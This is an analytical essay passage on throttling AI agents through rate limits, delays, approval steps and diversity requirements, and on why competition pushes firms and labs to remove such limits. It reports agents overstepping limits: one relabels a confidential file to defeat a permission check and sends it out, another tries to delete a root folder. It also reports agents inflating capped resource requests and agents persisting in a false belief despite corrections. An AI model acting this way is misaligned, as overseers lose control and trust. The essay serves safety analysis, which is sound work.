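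A shortage is also a poor safeguard because it makes agents more expensive for everyone, whether or not their tasks are harmful. Customers who can outbid others still get the capacity, and a harmful task may not need much of it. A clerk's limits gave better protection in one respect, because the clerk who slowed the work down could also notice that something was wrong with it.

### When a task needs a human

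Human limits come from the worker, so they affect a task only while it needs a human. Some tasks need one because a substitute would do them badly. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, describe a model by economist Annie Liang in which AI "clones" look for partners for their owners. The clones can search an unlimited population, but they represent their owners slightly wrongly. When enough characteristics matter to the match, a person does better by meeting just two people face to face. Hadfield and Koh also ask whether agents that make searching nearly effortless could cause congestion, which might cancel the gains even where the clones are fairly accurate. Human limits should last longer in work of this kind, though the model doesn't rule out agents that come to know their owners much better.

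Other tasks need a human only because a rule requires one. A law can require a judge to approve a warrant, and a company can require a colleague to approve a pull request. The judge and the colleague are naturally slow, but the requirement to involve them is imposed. The software company dropped human approval for some of its changes without making any reviewer faster or less tired. Step 2 is therefore secure only for work that AI cannot yet do well enough. Once an agent can process the files, the clerk's need for sleep slows the work only if somebody insists on using a clerk. Whoever can drop that requirement has much the same power as the engineer who can lift the agent's cap.

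## Rate limits, delays and diversity requirements for AI agents

An organisation that gives a clerk's work to AI agents but still wants time to catch a bad order has to build in that time. The main tools are rate limits, delays, approval steps and diversity requirements, each of which imitates something people provide without trying.

| Imposed limit | Human limit it imitates | Where its setting usually sits |
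|---|---|---|
| Rate limit | Slowness | Two numbers on the server that passes on the agent's requests |
| Delay | The time that handling by people takes | A holding time in a payment system or job queue |
| Approval step | The need for other people's cooperation | A list of actions that require sign-off |
| Diversity requirement | Separate lives and training | The file that assigns a model and instructions to each agent |

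*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a general design in which people give an agent a goal, constraints and a budget. The budget can cap the agent's time, spending, energy use or the amount of text it processes. Permission gates check the agent's actions, and a separate channel brings in a person when something needs approval. Whoever administers the software can usually change all of these.

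A limit can also be written into the agent's instructions, but then it works only if the model follows them. In *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 developers of agents at IBM, who typically relied on such instructions to say what an agent must not do. One admitted that agents can break these rules, so the constraints are "not really constraints". When a limit involves counting, it is safer for separate software to do the counting.

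### Rate limits

Engineers often enforce a rate limit with an algorithm called a *token bucket*, which comes from computer networking. Imagine a bucket that holds at most 20 tokens. Software adds a token every 36 seconds, or 100 an hour, and discards any that don't fit. Each file costs the agent one token, and when the bucket is empty the agent has to wait. (These tokens are only a count. They have nothing to do with the pieces of text, also called tokens, that language models process.)

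Suppose the agent has been idle, so the bucket is full, and it now asks for 50 files at once. The first 20 requests go through immediately and empty the bucket. The other 30 go through one at a time, 36 seconds apart, so the last one starts after 18 minutes. Some systems would reject those 30 instead of queueing them, and the agent would have to ask again. If the agent then stops making requests, the bucket refills in 12 minutes, and staying idle for longer adds nothing more to it.

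With capacity *b* and refill rate *f*, an agent can take at most *b* + *ft* actions in any period of length *t*. Here the limit is 120 files in any hour and 2,420 in any day. A million files would take about 417 days. The queue that releases one file every 36 seconds is a bucket with a capacity of one.

Engineers let rate limits allow bursts because work tends to arrive unevenly, and a rested clerk can also hurry for a while. The refill rate limits how much an agent can do in a day, while the capacity, or the largest burst allowed, limits how much it can do before anybody could react. If each action were a payment of $1,000, an agent with a capacity of 20 could send $20,000 at once.

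Counting actions also doesn't measure how much each one does. A token bucket could count deleting a machine's root folder, which contains everything else on the machine, as a single action. One IBM developer told Lee and colleagues that the company's cybersecurity team had flagged an IT agent for trying to find and delete the root folder.

The cap's biggest weakness is that somebody can copy the agent. If each of *m* agents has its own bucket, together they can take *m*(*b* + *ft*) actions. A thousand copies can get through 20,000 files immediately and 100,000 an hour afterwards, so they finish the million files in 9.8 hours. The director gets the files overnight without anyone breaking or editing the cap. Hiring a thousand clerks instead would take months and a large payroll, and any of them might object to the order.

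The remedy is to make all the copies share one rate limit. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework prepared for the Australian government, suggests hard limits on actions, resources and tool use, either for each agent or for a whole group working under one coordinating agent. It also suggests limiting how many sub-agents can run at once. Sub-agents can keep running after someone stops the agent that launched them, so the framework adds automatic expiry times and a shutdown signal that passes from each agent to its sub-agents.

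A shared rate limit works only if the software can tell which agents should share it. This is fairly easy inside one company, but on the open internet one owner can register many agents under different names. Reid and colleagues give the example of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. It had more than 1.5 million agents, but security researchers could identify only about 17,000 human owners. That is about 88 agents per owner, so a cap on each account would let the average owner do about 88 times as much as the cap allows a single agent. The framework recommends tying every agent to a verified owner, but acknowledges that nobody has the authority to issue identities to all the agents on the internet.

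Agents that know about a cap may also request the full amount allowed when they need less. In an experiment in *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (Abdullah X, 2026), four agents shared 100 units of computing capacity and each submitted one request. Software cut any request above 30 down to 30. Agents that needed less than 30 asked for exactly 30 in 2 of 512 requests when they did not know the cap, and in 23 of 512 when they did. The effect was small, and the number fell to zero when agents were told to ask only for what the task needed.

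Reid and colleagues similarly recommend secret thresholds for automatic circuit breakers, which slow or pause a whole system when total use passes a set level. Secrecy is meant to stop agents from gaming the thresholds, but it also makes them harder for outsiders to check.

### Delays against detection time

A delay puts time between the decision to act and the action's effect. It helps only if it is long enough for somebody to notice a problem, decide what to do and stop the action.

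Suppose an agent orders the permanent deletion of some files, and the system holds the order for *D* hours. A supervisor checks pending deletions every morning at nine and needs two hours to investigate and cancel a bad one. If the order is equally likely to arrive at any time of day, the chance of stopping it is (*D* − 2)/24, for *D* between 2 and 26. If the supervisor checks every hour instead, the chance is *D* − 2, for *D* between 2 and 3.

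| Length of delay | Chance of stopping the order, one check a day | Chance with a check every hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0% | 0% |
| 3 hours | 4% | 100% |
| 8 hours | 25% | 100% |
| 14 hours | 50% | 100% |
| 26 hours | 100% | 100% |

The one-hour delay postpones every deletion without preventing any. A three-hour delay with hourly checks protects as well as a 26-hour delay with daily checks, so paying for better monitoring can be cheaper than lengthening the delay. If nobody checks between Friday morning and Monday morning, the delay has to be 74 hours. These figures assume that the supervisor recognises every bad order. A supervisor who recognises 60 per cent of them will stop at most 60 per cent, however long the delay.

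Reid and colleagues propose delays for two purposes, one of which is to slow down feedback loops in markets. For example, thousands of shopping agents might switch to the cheapest insurer at once, then all leave when it raises its price in response. A compulsory pause between each agent's decision and its purchase would give sellers and regulators time to react.

The other purpose is to let people cancel a deal. For example, a company might authorise its purchasing agent to spend up to $20,000, realise during several days of negotiation that it meant $10,000, and correct the figure. If the agent checked its authority only at the start, it could close a deal above the new limit. A cooling-off period would let the company withdraw, provided someone looked at the deal before the period ended.

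Reviewers who notice a problem also need the power to act on it. The AI Village is a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a digital workspace. In mid-2025, according to Reid and colleagues, one agent there invented a contact list of 93 people. Another created an empty file with a matching name, and the other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days looking for it, although people repeatedly told them it wasn't real. The search ended only when a person intervened. People had noticed the problem early, so a longer delay would not have helped. Under the framework, reviewers should therefore have the authority to stop an agent, withdraw its access and undo its work.

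### Approval steps

A delay lets an action go ahead unless somebody objects in time, while an approval step blocks it until somebody agrees. The difference matters most when reviewers cannot keep up, because a delay then lets unreviewed actions through.

If a proper review takes five minutes, one person can check only 12 of the 100 files an agent processes in an hour. A delay lets the other 88 go ahead unreviewed, and lengthening it only postpones them. Requiring approval for each file instead slows the agent to the reviewer's natural limit of 12 an hour, which is the main attraction of approval steps and the main reason people find them annoying.

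The obvious way for reviewers to speed things up is to approve requests without reading them, as many did at the software company that doubled its output. According to Reid and colleagues, this happens because reviewers come to trust automated work too much, repeated requests wear them down, and over time they may lose the skills they need to spot mistakes. The framework suggests setting a maximum load for each reviewer and tracking how long requests wait and how long reviewers spend on each one. When the load is too high, the system should slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or bring in more reviewers. An organisation can also slip known errors into the queue and count how many the reviewers catch.

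Another option is to have people review only the actions that are risky or hard to reverse. If software can pick out the riskiest tenth of the 100 files, one reviewer can keep up. The safeguard then depends on how accurately the software sorts, because no one will review a dangerous action that it labels routine.

An approval step also depends on where the software checks for permission. Abdullah X tested this in a simulation where a planning agent works for an organisation called Alpha and has a confidential file. The agent can give the file to a specialist inside Alpha or to one at another organisation, Beta, but Beta may receive it only with approval or, in some scenarios, after an authorised removal of sensitive content. Using Beta earns 10 points, or 9 with approval. The reward for staying inside Alpha falls from 10 points to 2 across the scenarios, which makes obeying the rule less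 attractive. Four language models each went through 96 scenarios under six sets of rules, giving 384 runs for each set.

| Rules in force | Runs with a violation | Tasks completed within the rules |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46 (12.0%) | 86.5% |
| Short instruction | 27 (7.0%) | 90.9% |
| Detailed instruction | 0 | 95.1% |
| Detailed instruction plus the file's original permission | 7 (1.8%) | 93.5% |
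| Software check of the file's current label | 22 (5.7%) | 93.2% |
| Software check of the file's original permission | 0 | 95.6% |

Two sets of rules resulted in no violations. Under the detailed instruction, the agents never tried to send the file improperly. Under the check of the original permission, they tried in 51 runs, and the software stopped them every time. In 44 of those runs, the agent then finished the task properly.

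All 22 violations under the other software check happened in scenarios where an ordinary change to the file could also change its label. In one run, the agent saw that the label forbade the transfer, relabelled the file and sent it to Beta. The software read the current label, as designed, but the agent could remove its own limit by editing that label.

The experiment doesn't show that instructions work better than software. The detailed instruction said that relabelling does not lift a restriction, while agents under the weaker check learned only that the software would look at the current label. Abdullah X built the loophole on purpose. DeepSeek V3.2 alone accounted for 18 of the 22 violations. The study concerns multi-agent safety, but only the planning agent made decisions in this part. Zero violations in 384 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1 per cent, so an agent that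 makes 100 such decisions an hour could still break the rule about once an hour.

Even approval steps that work make an agent less useful. The IBM developers whom Lee and colleagues interviewed often reduced risk by narrowing what an agent could do or by adding human oversight, which took away some of the independence that made the agent useful. They also lacked reliable ways to tell whether their controls worked. All 35 worked at IBM, but the trade-off probably exists wherever people build agents.

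### Diversity requirements and correlated errors

Two copies of one model have the same weights, the numbers set during training, so they should give the same answer to the same input when randomness is turned off. Turning randomness on adds some variety, so one copy may make a mistake that another avoids. But if the model learned something wrong in training, all the copies share that error.

A diversity requirement tries to recreate the variety found among human reviewers by making agents that share a decision differ in model, instructions, information or operator. To see how much variety is enough, suppose that *n* judges' errors all have the same variance *v*, and that the correlation between any two judges' errors is *r*. The variance of their average error is then

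*v*(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*.

For *m* fully independent judges, it would be *v*/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent judgements:

*m* = *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

A hundred agents count as a hundred independent judgements when the correlation *r* is 0, about nine when it is 0.1, about two when it is 0.5, and one when it is 1. Most of this drop occurs at small correlations. The effective number cannot exceed 1/*r*, however many agents join. With a hundred agents and *r* at 0.5, doubling the number of agents gains almost nothing, while halving the correlation raises the effective number from about two to almost four.

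*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of whether different models make the same mistakes. It compared the answers of 71 models on one public leaderboard and 349 on another, using more than 12,000 multiple-choice questions from each. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on the first leaderboard, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen at random, and 42 per cent of the time on the second, compared with 13 per cent.

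These agreement rates measure how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. They are not values of *r*, which depends on whether the models get the same questions wrong. If every question had one tempting wrong answer, two models might always choose it when they erred, even if an error by one made an error by the other no more likely. Their agreement rate would then be 100 per cent and *r* would be zero.

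Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture agreed more in their errors. More accurate models also agreed more in their errors, even when they came from different companies, which is more worrying for a diversity requirement. An organisation that picks the best model from each of several suppliers may therefore get less variety than it expects. Kim and colleagues also cite Wenger and Kenett, who found that different models' responses to creative tasks resemble one another much more than people's do.

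Studies from 2026 have estimated correlations that do fit the formula. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Across 1,000 items, their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, which makes the nine judges worth 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When the judges were unanimous, they were right 90.9 per cent of the time, compared with 99.99 per cent for equally accurate independent judges.

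*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a lower correlation among ten models that judged which of two answers was better. Changing the model family, the instruction style or the random starting point of training did not eliminate the shared errors. *RoPoLL* (2026) found higher correlations in a pool of 13 judges, but these seem to compare the judges' scores rather than their errors, so judges who agreed because they were right would also raise the correlations.

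| Panel | Judges | Average correlation | Effective number | Most that any number of judges could reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | 10 | 0.206 | 3.5 | 4.9 |
| Kohli | 9 | 0.391 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| *RoPoLL*, answers rated by people | 13 | 0.49 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| *RoPoLL*, answers rated by GPT-4 | 13 | 0.71 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

Kohli reports an effective number of 5.79 for human annotators on the same sentences, which suggests that people's errors are less alike than models'. However, the comparison favours people, because the "correct" answer was whatever most of 100 human annotators had chosen. A model that avoided a mistake most people make would count as wrong.

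When models make errors this similar, a majority vote can be less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3 per cent of questions correctly, while the best single model managed 90.5 per cent. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 per cent of questions, so the vote was often wrong even when a model had the right answer. Part of the gap between the vote and the best model may simply come from weaker models outvoting better ones.

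Diversity can also disappear during a discussion. Developers train models to be agreeable, and Reid and colleagues point to evidence that agents drift towards the answer the group seems to favour. They suggest having each agent answer before it sees the others' answers, changing the order in which agents speak, and making one of them argue the opposite case. These precautions are sensible and easy to take, but they mainly preserve whatever disagreement the agents started with. The agents who searched for the imaginary contact list came from several companies, and the false belief still spread among them.

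A diversity requirement can lapse without anyone changing its setting. A supplier might replace the model behind a product, or two suppliers might build on the same model. The file would still list four different products, but they would run on fewer than four independent models.

### When agents act alike

Agents that reason similarly can cause trouble even when they never vote. In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) had small groups of agents compete for a limited resource, such as electricity or computing power. In each round, every agent decided whether to request one unit, without communicating with the others. If more agents requested a unit than the system could serve, it overloaded. An agent scored a point if it made a request and the system didn't overload, or if it held back and the system did. Otherwise, it lost a point. The agents could see how many requests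 had been made in recent rounds.

With four agents and two units, the system overloads when three or four agents ask for a unit. If each agent flipped a coin to decide whether to ask, this would happen 31.25 per cent of the time (5 of 16 cases). Groups of smaller language models overloaded the system in 53.8 per cent of rounds, and groups of larger ones in 72.5 per cent. Mori and Johnson suggest that agents who reason in the same way from the same history tend to reach the same decision at the same time.

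The comparison between large and small models is weak because the 43 runs also varied the agents' assigned personalities and how randomness entered their choices. The models are no longer current. It is also unclear whether people would have done better, since earlier experiments with human players of this game also found frequent extremes.

With three agents and one unit, a group assigned cautious personalities overloaded the system in 25 per cent of rounds, while a group assigned optimistic ones did so in 89 per cent. Yet the optimistic group scored 2.98 out of 3 on a measure of diversity based on correlations. The measure tracks whether agents' choices vary together, and these agents' choices barely varied because they asked for the unit almost every time. Even three independent agents would overload the system in about 90 per cent of rounds if each asked 80 per cent of the time.

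Agents can pass a test of independence and still all lean the same way, which is a problem for diversity requirements. Hadfield and Koh point out that in a large market, shopping agents' mistakes leave prices informative as long as the mistakes are independent and average out to zero. If the agents all favour the same marketplace, their mistakes don't average out to zero. A good diversity requirement would therefore have to test for shared leanings as well as correlated errors.

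For a resource like electricity, a shared rate limit may be the simpler solution. If there are two units and the system grants only two requests, it cannot overload, however similar the agents are. The system could also add randomness to each agent's final decision. In some runs, software reversed an agent's choice 15 per cent of the time, which kept decisions more varied than adjusting the randomness of the model's text did.

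### What the limits leave out

A rate limit can slow an agent to a clerk's pace without making it give each file a clerk's attention. A clerk who takes several minutes over a file spends at least some of that time reading it, while an agent held to one file every 36 seconds may finish in one second and do nothing for the other 35. A rate limit also doesn't encourage selectivity the way expense did when it led police to save month-long surveillance for serious cases. Under a cap of a hundred files an hour, the hundredth file costs no more than the first, so the director has little reason to leave any of the allowance unused. Charging for each action would work more like the old limit of expense, though a rich enough director could still pay.

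A delay imposed on an AI agent may not bring the scrutiny that came with slow human decisions. A decision moved slowly through an office because several people handled it, whereas an agent's order may sit in a holding queue without anyone seeing it. To make the delay useful, an organisation has to assign someone to review the order, which means paying for some of the labour that the agents were supposed to save.

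An approval step usually brings back only one or two people. If each person has a 1 per cent chance of revealing the plot, it would stay secret about 5 per cent of the time with three hundred participants, but 99 per cent of the time with a single approver. The approver may also see only a summary written by an agent, whereas each of the three hundred participants would have seen part of the plan directly.

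At best, diversity requirements lead agents to make different errors, without giving them different interests. A soldier may refuse to fire on a crowd because he has relatives in it or fears a trial if the government falls. An agent, as Reid and colleagues note, faces no real consequences for breaking an organisation's standards of conduct. A ruler who has to use models from four companies can still look for four that will obey.

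## Who can remove a limit, and why competition leads them to

The director's office probably rents access to the model behind its agent, either from the model's developer or from a cloud provider. Developers and cloud providers set their own caps, and governments can change the rules they operate under. Agents have sometimes got round limits by themselves, as Torreggiani, Rogers and Chowdhury describe in *AI adoption should not outpace our ability to control it* (2026), but steps 4 and 5 of the argument concern people with the power and a motive to remove a limit.

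### The holders of one rate limit

A typical agent's speed depends on limits controlled by six kinds of holder. The times below are rough estimates of how long each holder needs to remove a limit once it wants to.

| Holder | What it can change | What it gains from removal | How fast it can act |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Caps and approval prompts in personal settings | Finished work sooner | Seconds |
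| Deploying firm | Caps on its own accounts and agents | More output from the same staff | Minutes |
| Model developer | Caps on each customer | More usage to bill | Minutes to days |
| Computing provider | Quotas on each account | More computing to sell | Minutes to days |
| Regulator | Rules, guidance and how strictly it enforces them | Investment, and fewer complaints from industry | Days to stop enforcing a rule, months or years to change it |
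| Legislature | The law itself | Economic growth, and support from firms and voters who want it | Usually months or years |

Anthropic's *Rate limits*, a page for customers of its Claude models, explains how two of these layers fit together. A customer can cap each of its workspaces, on a web page or with a program. Anthropic also caps the customer as a whole, and that cap applies even if the workspace caps add up to more. An agent can go only as fast as the lowest cap allows, so removing that cap speeds it up only until it reaches the next one.

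The next limit may be much higher. On its highest standard tier, Anthropic lets a customer send Claude Fable 5.2 up to four million tokens a minute. If each file is 1,000 tokens long and the agent writes no more than 200 tokens about it, the director could finish a million files in just over four hours. Under the office's cap of a hundred files an hour, the job would take more than a year. Anthropic says its limits exist to prevent misuse, manage capacity, avoid accidental overspending and share resources fairly. None of these aims requires an agent to work slowly enough for a person to catch a bad order. Customers can also move to a higher tier as they use the service more, so the limit tends to rise for those most likely to reach it.

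Cloud providers have similar powers. According to *Quotas for Amazon Bedrock*, Amazon Web Services may change an account's default quotas because of its region, payment history, fraud or an approved request for a higher quota.

Governments often recommend limits without requiring them. In January 2026, Singapore launched guidance for organisations that deploy agents. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the country's digital ministry (MDDI), describes the guidance as recommending technical and other measures to reduce risk. A firm that finds a recommended limit inconvenient can drop it without waiting for the regulator to change the guidance.

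Binding rules are slower to change, but they also take longer to write. In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen estimated that regulators typically need six to ten years to develop adequate detailed rules. Agents could change greatly in that time.

### How many holders must agree

Giving more people control over a limit can strengthen or weaken it. If each of them can change the limit alone, every added person is one more who could remove it, and it lasts only until the first one does. If they must all agree, every added person is one more who could refuse, and the limit stays in place until the last one consents.

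Suppose a limit has five holders, and each wants to remove it in a given year with probability 0.2, independently of the others. If any one can remove it, the chance of removal that year is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 per cent. If three must agree, the chance is 5.8 per cent. If all five must agree, it is 0.2⁵, or 0.032 per cent, which is about one year in three thousand.

Now suppose that in one year out of ten an event makes all five holders want removal at once, and that in the other years each independently wants it with probability 1/9. Each holder's overall chance of wanting removal is still 0.1 + 0.9 × 1/9 = 0.2, but the chance that all five agree is now 0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)⁵, or about 10 per cent.

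| Holders who must agree | One year, independent | One year, shared shock | Ten years, independent | Ten years, shared shock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | 67% | 50% | over 99% | over 99% |
| Any three | 5.8% | 11% | 45% | 69% |
| All five | 0.032% | 10% | 0.32% | 65% |

The shared shock makes unanimous removal about three hundred times more likely. It also makes a rule that needs five signatures hardly better than one that needs three. A sixth or seventh signature would add almost no protection, because the shock would affect those holders too. As with panels of similar models, adding one holder whom the shock doesn't affect would help more.

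Competition is a shock of this kind. If a foreign rival removes the caps on its agents, the director's office starts losing work and wants its own agent to go faster. The developer wants to keep the office as a customer, the cloud provider wants to sell the extra computing, and ministers hear that strict rules are causing job losses. They all now want looser limits for the same reason, which matters for any legal rule that requires several bodies to consent.

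Reliance on the same few models could spread such pressure further. The AI Agent Index's *Further Details* reports that most of the thirty prominent agents it covers, as of the end of 2025, depend on the GPT, Claude or Gemini model families. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* quotes one of its researchers, Leon Staufer, warning that the effects of a change in one model's price or safety could spread across hundreds of agents. A price cut could lead hundreds of firms to reconsider their caps in the same week.

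Shocks can also help keep a limit in place, since a frightening accident may leave every holder unwilling to remove it for years. The probabilities here are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. But anyone who relies on unanimity has to ask what could change all the holders' minds at once.

### Why removing a limit can pay

Competition gives holders a motive to remove limits even when everyone would be better off if all the limits stayed. Suppose five firms run agents under similar caps. A firm that removes its cap gains 3 units of profit, 0.75 from each of its four rivals. Faster agents also cause more accidents, so each removal does 10 units of harm, 2 to each of the five firms.

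| Rivals that have removed their caps | Profit change if the firm keeps its cap | Profit change if it removes its cap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +1 |
| 1 | −2.75 | −1.75 |
| 2 | −5.5 | −4.5 |
| 3 | −8.25 | −7.25 |
| 4 | −11 | −10 |

A firm is 1 unit better off removing its cap whatever its rivals do, because it gains 3 units and bears only 2 units of the harm it causes. Every firm can reason this way, so all five remove their caps. The gains then cancel out and each firm loses 10. A manager might think removing the caps is a mistake and still order it, because a firm that keeps its cap while the others remove theirs loses 11.

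A firm suffers the same harm from its rivals in both columns, so that harm doesn't affect its choice. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result in a model of a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of work. In that model, a catastrophe would hit every racer, so the risk of one cancels out when each compares its options and does not deter any of them.

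Economists call this structure a prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) attributes this view of the race to people who favour racing, then objects that they probably overestimate the reward and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. The second objection is fair if rivals watch each other. A firm that expects four others to follow if it removes its limit is choosing between payoffs of 0 and −10.

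To see what else could change the choice, let *g* be the firm's gain over its rivals, *H* the total harm, *s* the share of it that falls on the firm and *p* the penalty it expects. Removal pays only if

*g* > *sH* + *p*.

In the example, *g* is 3, *sH* is 2 and *p* is zero, so any expected penalty above 1 makes keeping the cap the better choice. If a regulator catches half of removals, the penalty has to exceed 2. Keeping the cap is also the better choice when the harm falls mainly on the firm that removes it. A firm that bears 60 per cent of the harm would gain 3 and lose 6 by removing the cap.

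Having fewer firms would also help, provided the gain stayed the same. With three firms, each would bear a third of the harm, or 3.33, which is more than the gain. Greater harm would have the same effect. If each removal did 20 units of harm, a firm's share would be 4 and it would keep its cap. The incentive to remove a limit is strongest when the damage is small, or when most of it falls on people outside the industry. If the public bears 80 per cent of the original 10 units, each firm bears only 0.4, and a firm gains 2.6 more by removing its cap than by keeping it.

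Firms that compete year after year can also threaten one another. Suppose all five keep their caps, on the understanding that if one firm removes its cap, the rest will remove theirs for good. A firm that removes its cap first gains 1 in the first year and loses 10 in every later year. It will keep its cap unless it values next year's profit at less than an eleventh of this year's, which almost no firm does. But the threat works only if rivals find out, and a cap set by a number in a configuration file is easy to change secretly.

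### Races to develop AI

A laboratory that develops its models more slowly than it could, to leave time for safety work, has imposed friction on itself and is the holder of that limit. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how competition weakens such restraint. In the model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures how much the teams dislike losing to each other.

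Suppose first that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. All the teams choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one of them cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning is worth *se* more to it than letting another team win. But the cut also makes a disaster more likely by *ε* whenever the team would have won anyway, which costs it *ε*/*n*. A team has no reason to change its safety level when the benefit and cost are equal:

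*se*/*μ* = 1/*n*, so *s* = *μ*/(*en*).

The chance of disaster is then 1 − *μ*/(*en*), or zero if *μ* is at least *en*. Armstrong and his co-authors also solved the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when *μ* is 1:

| Teams | Enmity *e* | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
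|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More teams and more enmity between them generally make disaster more likely. However, when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot, extra teams can reduce the danger, because a weak team that cuts corners is then less likely to win. Disaster is least likely when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals'. A team that knows it is behind, or that a rival is close, can tell when cutting corners would help it win. Armstrong and colleagues describe a ratchet effect, in which each team cuts its precautions slightly in response to the others until no team gains by cutting further.

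A laboratory that slows down alone does little to reduce the risk in such races. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three laboratories during the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, racing laboratories get through this period in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. A common rule on how much computing each may use to make models more capable would lengthen the period to 69 months and cut the chance to 4.1 per cent. If only one laboratory adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down only part of the way, and the risk falls much less. Each laboratory also races harder when there are more of them.

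Gan separates two motives for racing, both of which are also present in the five-firm example. Each laboratory bears only part of the risk it creates, and arriving early improves its chance of winning a commercial prize. The effect attributed to each motive depends on which one Gan removes first. Averaged over both orders, competition for the prize accounts for 65 per cent of the difference in catastrophe risk between racing and a common rule. Penalties that make a laboratory bear more of the harm would therefore leave much of the pressure to race unless they were large enough to outweigh the prize as well.

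These figures are less informative than they look, because Gan assumed the race and used the model to examine what could explain it. The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from a scenario by a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, and Gan set the strength of the contest so that the laboratories would choose to race at that speed. The results about one laboratory acting alone, and about extra laboratories, depend less on the exact numbers.

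Competing firms may sometimes restrain themselves. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two profit-seeking firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and once the leading firm's capability gets ahead of that research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If this risk is low, the only stable pattern is a race. If it is high, the firms pace themselves to let safety research catch up, without a government forcing them. In between, either pattern can last, and the outcome depends largely on what each firm expects the other to do. Faster safety progress and greater patience also favour restraint.

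This is the most serious theoretical challenge to step 5, because two firms that care only about profit keep a limit that either could drop. But it offers the least protection against a hazard that looks small. A firm might reasonably race despite a 1 per cent annual chance of disaster, yet if that chance stayed constant, the cumulative chance of a disaster would pass 50 per cent after 69 years.

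Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities for a while, whereas Armstrong and colleagues found that ignorance makes a race safer. The results differ because teams in the older model choose their precautions only once, so they can use information only to decide when to take fewer precautions. Firms that can respond to each other need information to detect and answer a rival that abandons restraint. An agent's rate limit is closer to the case where firms can respond, since whoever controls the limit can change it at any time.

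Real people may not calculate like the firms in these models. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), participants raced in pairs. In each round, each participant chose safe development, which moved them one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. Unsafe choices raised the participant's own risk of a setback after winning or drawing, up to 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group. Each race lasted at least five rounds, and every round after that had a 20 per cent chance of being the last.

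Participants often chose unsafe development even when the maximum risk was 90 per cent. The researchers had predicted that participants would choose it less often when the maximum was 90 per cent than when it was 60, and that attitudes to risk would help explain their choices. The data supported neither prediction. In analyses the researchers had not planned, participants were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so. Falling behind also seemed to matter, but the evidence for that was weaker.

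This analysis was unplanned, so the pattern may be due to chance, and a participant in a game has less to lose than a company. Still, many participants in this experiment took the risk even though it fell entirely on them. Making those who remove a limit bear the harm may deter them less than the five-firm calculation suggests, at least once a rival has pulled ahead.

### Drift without a decision

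People can also wear a limit down gradually instead of removing it all at once, as Rasmussen described. He pictured everyday work as movement within a space with three edges. Crossing the first puts an organisation out of business, crossing the second gives staff more work than they can manage, and crossing the third makes the work unsafe. Managers push for efficiency, which moves work away from the financial edge, and staff look for easier ways to do their jobs, which moves it away from overload. Both pressures move the work towards the safety edge.

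People constantly vary how they do things, and Rasmussen compared these variations to the random motion of gas molecules. Under steady pressure to reduce cost and effort, the variations add up to a drift in one direction. Eventually an ordinary slip is enough to cause an accident, and investigators can usually find someone who broke a rule, because hardly anyone follows rules to the letter.

An agent's cap could drift in the same way. Suppose the director raises the limit of a hundred files an hour by 5 per cent every month to clear a small backlog. The limit is about 180 after a year and about 1,040 after four years, though no one decided to let the agent work ten times as fast. Drift can also bypass a requirement for agreement, since an office that requires three signatures to delete a cap may require only one to raise it slightly.

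Having several safeguards can hide the drift because, as Rasmussen observed, weakening one has no visible effect when defences overlap. Suppose a bad order has to get past a rate limit, a delay and a human reviewer. If each independently misses 10 per cent of bad orders, all three miss one in a thousand. If three departments each let their own safeguard slip until it misses 30 per cent, all three miss 27 in a thousand. The system is then 27 times worse, though each department sees its own safeguard become only three times worse. Rasmussen thought that something like this preceded the Zeebrugge ferry disaster.

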